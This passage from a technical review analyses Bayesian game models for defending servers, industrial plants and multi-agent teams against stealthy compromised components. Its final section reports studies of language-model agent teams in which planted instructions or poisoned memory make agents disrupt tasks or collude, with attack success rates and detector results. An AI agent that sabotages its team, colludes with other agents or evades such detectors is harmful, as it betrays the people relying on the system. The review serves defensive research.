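An attacker who imitates a healthy server gives up the harm it could be doing. A two-period game shows when this imitation is worthwhile. In the first period, a compromised server either attacks or behaves normally. The defender sees whether there was an alert and can then reset the server, which removes the attacker but lowers the defender's payoff by 4. A compromised server that is not reset attacks in the second period, since it no longer has any reason to hide, and lowers the defender's payoff by 10. The defender should therefore reset the server if it believes the probability of compromise is above 0.4.

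Suppose first that an attack in the first period does 6 in damage. If the defender resets the server only after an alert, an attacker who strikes at once escapes the reset 40% of the time and does 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 in damage on average. An attacker who waits escapes 90% of the time and does 9 on average, so the attacker strikes at once. The defender's belief then rises to 0.6 after an alert and falls to 0.1 otherwise, which makes resetting only after an alert the defender's best response. These two strategies form a pure equilibrium.

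If the early attack does only 2 in damage, striking at once does 2 + 4 = 6, so the attacker prefers to wait for 9. But if compromised servers always wait, an alert leaves the defender's belief at 0.2, and the defender shouldn't reset. The attacker could then strike in both periods without risk and do 12 in damage. As with the unreliable indicator, each side's best response gives the other a reason to change strategy, so no pure equilibrium exists.

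In the mixed equilibrium, a compromised server attacks in the first period with probability 1/3, and the defender resets after 40% of alerts. A compromised server then sets off an alert with probability 0.27. After an alert, the defender believes the server is compromised with probability exactly 0.4, and so is indifferent between resetting it and leaving it running. The attacker does 9.6 in damage on average whether it strikes early or waits, compared with 12 if there were no resets. More than half of the reduction is early damage that the attacker gives up to stay hidden, so an alarm system can reduce damage even if it rarely catches anyone.

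Huang and Zhu call a strategy "pooling" if the attacker behaves like a legitimate user, and "separating" if each type behaves differently. The mixed equilibrium lies between the two.

### A stealthy attacker in a chemical plant

Huang and Zhu apply a multi-stage game to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test case. It makes two liquid products from four gases. The attacker wants to make the plant less profitable without setting off an alarm or shutting it down, because a shutdown would reveal the attack and lead the operator to fix the weakness. The game has three stages:

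1. A user emails ordinary employees, managers or fake profiles that the defender has created as bait. The defender can train employees or managers to recognise malicious emails, or save the cost of training.
2. From an employee's or manager's computer, the user may request wider access rights, and the defender permits or restricts the request. A user who took the bait is in quarantine.
3. The user sends commands to the plant's sensors, with or without encryption. Wider access lets an attacker falsify more readings for longer.

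Legitimate users also send emails, request access and encrypt their messages, so none of these actions reveals an attacker. The defender's type, sophisticated or primitive, is hidden too. A sophisticated defender is better at catching attackers, so an attacker who believes it faces one may behave more cautiously. This gives a primitive defender a reason to imitate a sophisticated one.

To set the payoffs of the last stage, Huang and Zhu simulated the plant's hourly profit while an attacker falsified two sensors. In one run, the attacker doubled both readings, lost access to one sensor after 6 hours and lost access to the other after 36. The damage outlasted the attacker's access, with profit recovering partially about 16 hours after the first loss of access and returning to normal about 13 hours after the second.

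The game is difficult to solve because the best action now depends on what will happen later, while later beliefs depend on what the players do now. Huang and Zhu's algorithm starts with a guess at the beliefs for every stage. It solves the stages from last to first, uses the resulting strategies to update the beliefs from first to last, and repeats until the beliefs and strategies agree closely enough to form an approximate equilibrium.

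Such an iteration can fail to converge even when an equilibrium exists, contrary to what Huang and Zhu stated in 2018. In the two-period server game with early damage of 2, suppose the first guess for the belief after an alert is 0.6. The defender then resets, so the attacker waits. This lowers the belief to 0.2, so the defender stops resetting and the attacker strikes early, which raises the belief back to 0.6. The iteration repeats this cycle forever, although the game has a mixed equilibrium.

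Huang and Zhu conclude from the plant study that defending only at the last stage is usually too late, because a well-prepared attacker already has the access it needs. They also find that a defender who updates their beliefs pushes the attacker towards more cautious actions, which reduces the damage. Deceiving the attacker about the defender's type also helps, although the measures may inconvenience legitimate users.

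### Recovering a server when the belief passes a threshold

Hammar and Stadler designed a replicated service called TOLERANCE. Each node has a controller in a protected part of the machine, which they assume the attacker cannot reach. The controller counts alerts, updates its belief that the node is compromised, and replaces the node's software with a fresh copy if the belief is above a threshold.

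The update has one more step than in the example above, because an attacker may break in between periods. If this happens with probability p, the belief first rises from b to b + (1 − b)p, and the controller then applies Bayes' rule to the latest alerts. With the alert rates used earlier and p = 0.05, a long run of quiet periods would bring the belief down to about 4% but no lower.

The threshold comes from comparing two costs. A recovery costs 1, and leaving a compromised node running for one period costs η. If the future didn't matter, the controller should recover the node when ηb is at least 1. At η = 2 the threshold would be 0.5, so a single alert would be enough to take the belief from 0.2 past it. Recovery also prevents damage in later periods, so the optimal threshold is

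α = (1 − W)/η

where W is the extra future cost of waiting. Hammar and Stadler prove that a threshold rule is optimal under several conditions, one of which is that large numbers of alerts are more likely when a node is compromised. The controller also recovers each node on a fixed schedule, in case an intrusion causes no alerts. As a scheduled recovery approaches, the threshold rises, because an early recovery would soon be redundant.

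A central controller receives the beliefs from all the nodes and estimates how many are healthy. It removes nodes that stop reporting and decides whether to add a new one, aiming to keep the service available with as few nodes as possible. The best rule for deciding when to add a node is a random mixture of two thresholds. Hammar and Stadler's program computes this rule within two minutes for systems of up to 2,048 nodes.

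They tested TOLERANCE on a cluster of 13 machines with ten types of intrusion, in time steps of one minute. They compared it with three simpler methods, which represent most existing systems. With three replicas at the start and a scheduled recovery every 25 steps, the averages were as follows:

| Method | Service available | Steps from compromise to recovery | Share of time spent on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
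| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Scheduled recovery only | 93% | 8.6 | 4% |
| Scheduled recovery, with a new node when alerts reach twice their average | 94% | 6.6 | 3% |
| No recovery | 8% | Never recovered | 0% |

TOLERANCE responds about six times as fast as scheduled recovery but recovers nodes about twice as often. Its advantage in availability shrinks with frequent scheduled recoveries and more replicas. With nine replicas and a recovery every 15 steps, scheduled recovery alone kept the service available 99% of the time, compared with 100% for TOLERANCE. Without scheduled recoveries, the other methods left the service unavailable more than 80% of the time.

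The attacker in these tests followed a fixed script for breaking in and then chose at random whether a compromised replica would cooperate, stay silent or send random messages. It didn't adjust its behaviour to keep the belief below the threshold. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that an attacker could also trigger needless recoveries by causing many false alerts.

The assumption that nodes are compromised independently affects the beliefs as well as the risk of failure. Suppose two replicas share a flaw, so that either both are compromised or neither is, and the prior probability that both are compromised is 0.2. If an alert from one raises the belief that it is compromised to 0.6, the belief about the other should also rise to 0.6. Separate controllers would recover the first replica and leave the belief about the second at 0.2.

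### When the attacker can raise false alarms

The doctoral thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) turns TOLERANCE into a game. In each period, the attacker either tries to compromise a node or sets off a false alarm, and the controller either waits or recovers the node. The attacker knows whether the node is compromised and sees everything the controller sees, so it can calculate the controller's belief and how close that belief is to the threshold.

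An attacker can also do the reverse of imitation, using false alarms to make a healthy node look compromised. If false alarms raised the alert rate of healthy nodes from 0.1 to 0.6 in the earlier example, an alert would again leave the belief at 0.2. A controller that still used a rate of 0.1 would keep carrying out unnecessary recoveries.

Hammar proves that the game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A pure one exists if the controller can always tell whether the node is healthy, but otherwise the proof guarantees only a mixed one. The average cost in equilibrium is at most 1 per period, because the controller can choose to recover the node in every period.

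Against any given attacker strategy, the controller still has a best response that uses thresholds, so the program has to search only for those thresholds. With no scheduled recoveries there is just one threshold, and one search method found a good value for it in about 12 minutes, while a general dynamic programming method hadn't finished after 10,000 minutes (about a week). But a best response to one attacker strategy is not an equilibrium strategy, and a controller that always used the same threshold could become predictable.

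In Hammar's calculations, the equilibrium strategy performs better than recovering nodes on a schedule. The advantage shrinks as alerts from real attacks become harder to distinguish from false alarms. It also shrinks as undetected compromises do more damage, until the best strategy is to recover nodes almost constantly. A defender with poor detection may therefore gain little from the equilibrium strategy and could use a schedule instead.

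The thesis adds a second game for the central controller, in which the attacker chooses which nodes to attack in each period. This lets one attacker coordinate the timing of its attacks. However, Hammar still assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, so the game doesn't cover an exploit that works on every node at once.

### Teams that learn whom to trust

Writing out a game tree becomes impractical when many agents act over hundreds of steps. Li, Guo and colleagues instead let software agents learn by trial and error in simulation. Each agent sees only part of the situation. Each episode starts with a random draw of the agents' types, and an adversary's policy replaces a compromised agent's actions. The types stay fixed until the episode ends, and the adversary knows them.

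Li, Guo and colleagues say that earlier methods for training robust teams weight the possible types by the prior throughout the episode. Game theorists call this the *ex ante* view. Li, Guo and colleagues instead use the *ex interim* view, in which each agent acts on its current belief about its teammates.

In the water tank example, trusting the suspect sensor was worth 10 − 30p, and the fallback was worth 4. The two are equal at a prior of p = 0.2, so a controller that relies on the prior gets 4 whichever it chooses. If the controller instead updates p using alerts that occur at the rates given above, p falls to 0.1 after a quiet period, and trusting the sensor is worth 7. After an alert, p rises to 0.6, and the controller should use the fallback. Quiet periods occur 80% of the time, so the controller averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4. The average returns to 4 if the attacker can falsify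 readings without causing extra alerts.

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that the *ex interim* policy eventually does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst adversary. Their proof relies on beliefs converging to the truth as evidence accumulates, which requires compromised agents to behave differently from healthy ones. If a compromised agent imitates a healthy one perfectly, the belief stays at the prior, but the agent also does no harm while it imitates.

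Under either view, only a mixed equilibrium is guaranteed to exist. To find an equilibrium, Li, Guo and colleagues train three kinds of neural network:

- Policy networks, or "actors", choose actions for the cooperative agents and for the adversary.
- A "critic" estimates the long-term reward from a situation, given the agent's belief. It learns from a version of the Bellman equation, which says that the value of acting now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Here the cooperative agents try to raise that value and the adversary tries to lower it.
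- A belief network estimates each teammate's type from what the agent has seen and done. Exact use of Bayes' rule would require the other agents' policies, which an agent doesn't know once the team is in use.

The adversary learns faster than the cooperative agents, so it stays close to a best response while they slowly improve. Under certain assumptions, this process converges to an equilibrium with probability 1. How much training it takes, and whether it converges without those assumptions, are open problems.

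They tested the method on three tasks. In a small matrix game, agents earn rewards for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in another. In a foraging game, four agents collect food on a 12-by-12 grid. In the video game StarCraft II, four units fight three opponents, so if one of the four is an adversary, the sides are three against three. The tests included an adversary trained against the finished team, an agent acting at random, false observations, and attacks trained on other teams. Averaged over these conditions, the method's reward exceeded the baselines' by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft II.

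Against the trained adversary, the team did about as well as an ideal team whose members knew one another's true types. One baseline, a version of the method without the belief network, made mistakes that show why beliefs help. In one StarCraft battle, the adversary moved forward as if to help, and two damaged units retreated because they expected it to cover them. This left a third unit exposed, and the enemy destroyed it.

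Li, Guo and colleagues fix the team's policy before an attack begins, so the agents adapt only by updating their beliefs. The belief network learns from adversaries that appear in training, and a new adversary may behave differently. The most important limit is that each episode has only one adversary. Li, Guo and colleagues describe adding more as a straightforward extension, but several adversaries can coordinate.

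### Several hidden adversaries

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates this with an attack that first disrupts one agent and then the teammates who come to help it. Teams trained against attacks on a single agent learn to heal or guard the victim, and the second stage exploits that response. Existing robust policies fail against this coordinated attack, so the paper trains teams against it.

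Other successors drop the prior as well. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm that lets agents learn the correct long-term values even when attackers corrupt the messages between them. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) describe an extension of Li, Guo and colleagues' framework that protects against up to a set number of corrupted agents. Sun and Wang's own model allows a hidden group of any size, but the group stays the same throughout.

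In this model, a central controller plans an action for every agent, but compromised agents may take different actions instead. The controller sees the reward and the resulting state, but not which agents are compromised or what they did. Sun and Wang show that if the attackers see the current plan before acting, a deterministic policy is as good as any, because the attackers already know the result of any random choice. If they have to act without seeing the plan, randomizing can be essential.

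The controller also has to learn which plans are safe, and an attacker can prevent this by holding back. Suppose two plans both earn 0.5 as long as the attacker does nothing. In one possible world the attacker could reduce the first plan's payoff to 0, and in another it could reduce the second plan's payoff to 0. If it never does, the results are the same in both worlds, and the controller can't tell which plan is safe. However the controller divides its choices, it uses the vulnerable plan at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. Sun and Wang prove that no learning method can avoid this problem.

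They therefore split the controller's shortfall in security into two parts. The first compares its earnings with the best result it could guarantee against a worst-case attacker. Over K episodes, their algorithm keeps this part to roughly

H²S√(AK)

on average, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of possible plans at each step. Since √K grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. The second part is the additional damage the attacker could have done but didn't. It is zero if the attacker always does its worst, but it can grow in proportion to K if the attacker holds back, and the controller can't measure it from its own records.

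## How well does the defence do in tests, and what if its probabilities are wrong?

Li and colleagues tested the component game on the news website Znn.com, a standard example in the field. They kept the number of requests at 100 and varied the probabilities that Server2 and Server3 were compromised, each from 0 to 1. For every pair of probabilities, they solved the game and compared the result with a plan from probabilistic model checking. This technique models a system as a set of states with random moves between them and searches for the plan with the highest expected utility.

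The game's plans had an average utility of 80.39, about 15% more than the baseline's 69.85. The two methods tied when both servers were certainly healthy, and the game's advantage grew as the servers became more likely to be compromised.

### What the baseline was not told

A planner that maximises expected utility should do at least as well as the equilibrium in this test. A compromised server always discards its requests, so the two probabilities determine the expected utility of every way of dividing the requests. An exact planner given those probabilities picks the division with the highest expected utility. The equilibrium is one of these divisions, so its expected utility can't be higher.

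The baseline must therefore have lacked something, such as the probabilities, some of the possible plans or an exact search. Li and colleagues don't say what information they gave it, but a calculation from their printed parameters suggests that it lacked the probabilities. A load balancer that ignored them would send a third of the requests to each server. Compared with the best split for each pair of probabilities, it would lose about 10.4 on average if the probabilities rise in steps of 0.1, and about 9.7 if the steps are very fine, both close to the reported 10.54. If this explanation is right, the test measures the benefit of knowing which servers are suspect, and an ordinary planner with the same information would have gained just as much.

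### Checking the reported figures

Some of the other results don't fit the printed parameters. Li and colleagues report that Server1 receives about 84% of the requests when the other two servers are certainly compromised. The penalty is the square of a server's load above 50, divided by 25, where a text page counts as 1 and a multimedia page as 1.4. If Server1 receives D requests and is overloaded, the site earns

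- D − (D − 50)²/25 with text, which peaks at 56.25 when D is 62.5;
- 1.6D − (1.4D − 50)²/25 with multimedia, which peaks at about 65 when D is about 46.

At D = 84, serving text earns about 38 and serving multimedia loses about 48. The balancer should therefore send Server1 about 46 requests and let the compromised servers discard the rest. Server1 should also serve multimedia, but Li and colleagues report that it serves text in this case.

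The division of utility doesn't explain the difference. When both suspects are compromised, the balancer receives half the amount by which the site's utility exceeds Server1's earnings without a balancer. Those earnings don't depend on how the balancer splits the requests, so its share peaks at the same values of D as the site's utility.

The reported average for the game is also too low. With an even split, each healthy server earns 53.3 and no server is overloaded. The site then earns an average of 106.7 when all the probabilities are weighted equally, about 26 more than the reported average. The best splits would average about 117.

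Perhaps the results came from different parameters, the solver returned poor equilibria, or the average covers a different set of cases. Any of these would also make the match with 10.54 weaker evidence about the baseline. Zhang and colleagues repeat the same parameters and results in their extended study, so it doesn't provide a second test.

### Routing and water treatment

On the seven-node network, Li and colleagues compared the game with a greedy rule that always tries the shortest remaining route. N1 sends the packet to N2. If N2 sends it back, N1 uses N3, which tries N4 before N6. With probability p that N2 is compromised and q that N4 is, the greedy rule earns

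8(1 − p) + p(5 − 3q) = 8 − 3p − 3pq.

Li and colleagues report that the game always earns more than the greedy rule under attack, and that the gap is largest when both nodes are very likely to be compromised. The formula confirms the second point, since at p = q = 1 the game earns 6 and the greedy rule earns 2. But when both probabilities are low, the two methods choose the same routes and earn the same amount, for example 7.28 at p = q = 0.2. Averaged over all pairs of probabilities, the game earns about 6.61 and the greedy rule 5.75.

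The greedy rule does not use the probabilities p and q, so this comparison also measures the benefit of having them. An ordinary planner given p and q would find the same routes as the game, because a compromised node does the most harm by sending packets back, whichever route N1 chooses.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly compare their method with others for the water treatment plant. For example, they report a utility of 35 when pump P402 is compromised and the other components follow the equilibrium, but they don't report the utility if those components kept their normal settings, so the benefit of the equilibrium is unknown. A useful test would run the same attacks in the simulator against the plant's ordinary controller, and against a planner that used the same probabilities without a game.

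### A test on an energy network

In a later test, in *An AI-Enhanced Bayesian Game Defense Framework for Electrical-Thermal Coupled Integrated Energy Systems*, Yan, Cui and colleagues simulated a standard 33-node power network connected to a heating system by a small gas turbine, so an attack on the electrical side could also disturb the temperature. They set the turbine's parameters from measurements on a real 30-kilowatt machine.

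The game has two players, an attacker whose type is its capability and a defender whose type is its available resources. The defender learns by trial and error, keeping a score for each combination of attack and defence. The score falls as deviations in power and temperature grow and as the cost of the defence rises.

With the defence running, a mild false-data attack caused deviations of 2.4 kilowatts and 3.1 °C, while an attack combining false data with a flood of network traffic caused deviations of 7.8 kilowatts and 10.6 °C. Learning stabilised after about 12,000 to 14,500 rounds.

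Yan and colleagues conclude that their method significantly reduces the deviations. But their results table compares five attacks against the same defence, with no figures for an undefended network or a rival defence, so the size of any reduction is unclear.

Yan and colleagues' learning rule also has a weakness in how it estimates the value of future rounds. It takes the highest score over both sides' next actions, which amounts to assuming that the attacker will next do whatever suits the defender best. They treat the flattening of the learning curves as a sign of equilibrium, but a flat curve shows only that the strategies have stopped changing. To confirm an equilibrium, they would have to check whether either side could gain by switching strategies. They leave coordinated attackers to future work.

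### What a wrong probability costs

In the routing network, suppose N4 is risky enough that N3 uses N6. N1's average payoff is then 8 − 4p if it tries N2 and 6 if it uses N3, so it should try N2 when p is below 0.5. If N1's estimate of p is 0.4, it tries N2, with an expected payoff of 6.4. If p is really 0.7, the average payoff from N2 is only 5.2, which is 0.8 less than N1 would get by using N3.

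The mistake has a cost only because the belief and the truth are on opposite sides of 0.5. If p were really 0.49, a belief of 0.1 would be badly wrong but would cost nothing, since N1 would still choose correctly. A belief of 0.49 when the truth is 0.51 leads to the wrong choice but costs only 0.04. Whenever an error leads to the wrong choice here, the loss is

4 × |p − 0.5|,

where p is the true probability.

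The same error does more harm when the stakes are higher. In the water tank with a suspect pump, the valve's expected payoff when the water is low is 30 − 60p if it turns on and 0 if it turns off. The threshold is again 0.5, but if p is estimated at 0.4 and is really 0.7, the valve turns on and its expected payoff is −12 instead of 0.

Overestimating the probability of compromise may do less harm than underestimating it. In the earlier example of a suspect sensor, trusting it is worth 10 − 30p and the fallback is worth 4. A controller that estimates p as 0.1 when it is really 0.5 trusts the sensor and loses 9 compared with using the fallback. If it estimates p as 0.5 when it is really 0.1, it uses the fallback and loses only 3 compared with trusting the sensor. With only a rough estimate of p, it is safer here to guess too high.

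A defender can be unsure of the probability of compromise, p, and still choose the best action given what it knows. If N1 thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, it should act as if p were the average, 0.4, because its expected utility is linear in p. The average may not be enough when utility depends on whether two components are both compromised, because the defender then also needs to know how the two compromises are related.

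On the website, the balancer can move a few requests at a time, so small errors in the probabilities have little effect. Large errors can make using the estimates worse than ignoring them. Suppose the operator swaps the two suspects' probabilities, so that Server2 really has the 50% chance of being compromised and Server3 the 20% chance. The split of 41, 39 and 20 then earns about 120, while an even split, which ignores the suspicions, earns 123 and the best split earns 129.

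### When the attacker chooses what to compromise

So far, the true probability that a component is compromised has not depended on the defence. That is reasonable if an intruder has already taken a component and can't move to another. But if the attacker can choose a target after learning the defence, the defence changes the probabilities it relies on.

Suppose an attacker can take either N2 or N4, but not both, and a compromised node sends packets back. If N2 returns the packet, the operator can infer that N4 is healthy and use it. The utilities are as follows:

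| Plan | Attacker takes N2 | Attacker takes N4 |
|---|---|---|
| Try N2 first | 5 | 8 |
| Use N3, then N4 | 7 | 4 |
| Use N3, then N6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the attacker took N2 in 20% of past attacks and N4 in the other 80%. Trying N2 first seems to give an expected utility of 7.4, so the operator adopts that plan. An attacker who notices will switch to N2, which lowers utility to 5. The 20% figure was accurate for past attacks, but it stopped being accurate because the operator's reliance on it gave the attacker a reason to switch. If the operator then assumes N2 is the usual target and sends everything through N4, the attacker can switch again and lower utility to 4.

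To represent this, the modeller has to replace Nature's draw with a move by the attacker. The compromise probabilities are then part of the solution. In equilibrium, the attacker takes N2 two-thirds of the time and N4 one-third, which makes all three plans worth 6. The operator can guarantee 6 by always using N6. The modeller no longer needs a prior for N2 and N4, but has to know which components the attacker can reach and how hard each is to take.

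### Planning for the worst case

A robust game uses no prior and scores each strategy by its worst result over all the cases the modeller allows. With no information about N2, N1 has to allow for p = 1, where trying N2 is worth 4, so it always uses N3 and gets 6. If N2 is healthy, N1 gets 2 less on every packet than it would by using N2.

A less extreme version uses an estimate with a range around it. If 40 of 100 similar nodes turned out to be compromised, a 95% confidence interval for p is about 0.30 to 0.50. Even at the upper end, which is just under 0.5, N2 is worth slightly more than 6, so N1 can use it. If 8 of 20 were compromised, the estimate would be the same but the interval would be about 0.19 to 0.61. N2 could be worth less than 5.6, so N1 should use N3. More data narrows the range and reduces the payoff lost by being cautious, but past data may be a poor guide to an attacker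 who has changed targets.

Risk-sensitive games keep the prior but give more weight to bad outcomes. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty*, use conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose N1 considers the worst quarter. Trying N2 gives 8 if N2 is healthy and 4 if it is compromised. When p is below 0.25, the average over the worst quarter is

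[4p + 8(0.25 − p)]/0.25 = 8 − 16p.

This is above 6 only when p is below 0.125. The calculation is the same as multiplying p by four and then maximising the ordinary average, so it protects N1 if N1 has underestimated p by a factor of up to four.

For N1, more protection means using N2 less often. The last column shows the most each rule can give up when the estimate is correct:

| Rule | N1 tries N2 if its estimate is below | Greatest cost |
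|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best worst case within 0.1 of the estimate | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best average over the worst quarter | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| Best worst case with no prior | Never | 2 |

Eriksson and colleagues tested risk-sensitive versions of several learning methods on 100 randomly generated two-player games. When players switched to the risk-sensitive version of the best-performing method, their average utility fell from 6.01 to −4.21, while their risk-adjusted score rose from −9.40 to 23.73. That score can't be their average utility over the worst quarter of outcomes, because the worst-quarter average can't be higher than the overall average. The experiment shows that caution can greatly reduce average utility, but it isn't clear how much it protected the players.

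### When the players see different games

The common prior requires both sides to agree on the probabilities. A hypergame drops this requirement and gives each player its own model of the game. A player may also know that the other's model is different and take advantage of that difference.

With the unreliable indicator, for example, inverting the signal works only while the attacker thinks the valve still follows it. An attacker who sees the valve do the opposite will realise that their model is wrong and change tactics.

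Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*, model a defender who divides protection among several targets and an attacker who sees the defence and responds. Only the defender knows how the system is configured, so the attacker's type is what it believes about the configuration. They look for solutions in which neither side gains by changing strategy in the game it thinks it is playing, and neither sees the other do anything unexpected.

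They derive a condition under which the best leader-follower solution also has this property. In random games with five to ten targets and attacker types, every solution that met the condition was stable in this sense. The condition held for at least 75% of the stable solutions, but not all.

The paper also proves that the defender's strategy survives small errors in the estimated distribution of attacker types. The size of error it can tolerate depends on the payoffs, much as N1 can misjudge p without harm until the error crosses 0.5. In two simulated examples with three attacker types, the defence stayed the same under small changes to most of the distributions tested. The proof guarantees that the strategy still fits the defender's beliefs and the attacker's expectations after a small error, but it doesn't limit the damage from a large one.

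The main drawback for partial compromise is that the defender must know the true configuration, and an operator who doesn't know whether Server3 is healthy lacks that information.

### Evidence from teams of language-model agents

Companies increasingly build systems from software agents that run on large language models and message one another. An attacker can compromise an agent by changing its instructions or planting false material in its memory. These systems are a hard case for a Bayesian game because uncompromised agents often fail too.

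*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents on tasks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. When not under attack, the teams completed between 17% and 85% of harmless tasks, depending on the model and how the team was organised. Failure can therefore be weak evidence of compromise. Suppose the prior probability that a team has a compromised member is 0.2, and such a team fails 90% of its tasks. If uncompromised teams fail 15% of the time, one failure raises the probability to 0.6. If they fail 83% of the time, one failure raises it only to 0.21.

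A single agent instructed to disrupt the work succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases on one of the two software platforms. Pairs of colluding agents succeeded in 0% to 34%. Kavathekar and colleagues note that in several cases only one of the colluding agents completed its part, which lowered the score. The lower figures therefore don't show that collusion is less dangerous. The models were much older than today's best, so current success rates may be quite different.

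In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that learns only from normal conversations. It compares each agent's messages with those of its neighbours and of the whole team, and cuts off the three most unusual agents. Each test team had exactly three compromised agents, so the detector had the advantage of being set to remove the right number. After three rounds of messages, one set of attacks that planted malicious instructions in the agents' prompts had a success rate of 33% to 50% without a defence and 22% to 30% with the detector.

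Detectors trained on known attacks can do better, but they depend on the attack staying the same. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a detector gives a compromised agent a higher score than a healthy one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. A rival detector trained on labelled examples scored 94% to 96% against poisoned memories. When Miao and colleagues trained it on malicious prompts and tested it on poisoned memories, it scored only 60% to 64%, while their own detector scored 73% to 79%.

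A detector can have a high AUC and still produce scores that don't work as probabilities of compromise. If it gave every healthy agent 0.90 and every compromised one 0.91, its AUC would be perfect because it ranks every compromised agent above every healthy one. But a defender who used those scores as probabilities in the game would treat the whole team as hostile. The defender needs to check that, for example, about 40% of agents with a score of 0.4 are compromised.

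The influence of compromised agents can also spread during a task. In undefended teams of 20 agents, the success rate of one attack rose from 16% after the first round of messages to 30% after the third. The detector kept it between 4% and 6%. A healthy agent that believes a false message and repeats it still shares the team's goal, but its actions now help the attacker. A model with only healthy and compromised types, drawn once at the start, cannot represent such an agent. The modeller could add a "misled" type and let types change between rounds, with a probability that depends on whom each agent listens to.

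*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of these systems and found further problems with a fixed prior. Agents may create new agents during a task, so the compromised share can change even if no existing agent changes type. Agents that use the same model or sources may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers have also studied the spread of attacks much more than recovery from them, although false material can stay in a shared memory after its source has gone.

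Slow attacks remain largely untested. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that covers attacks in which material planted in one session causes harm in a later one.
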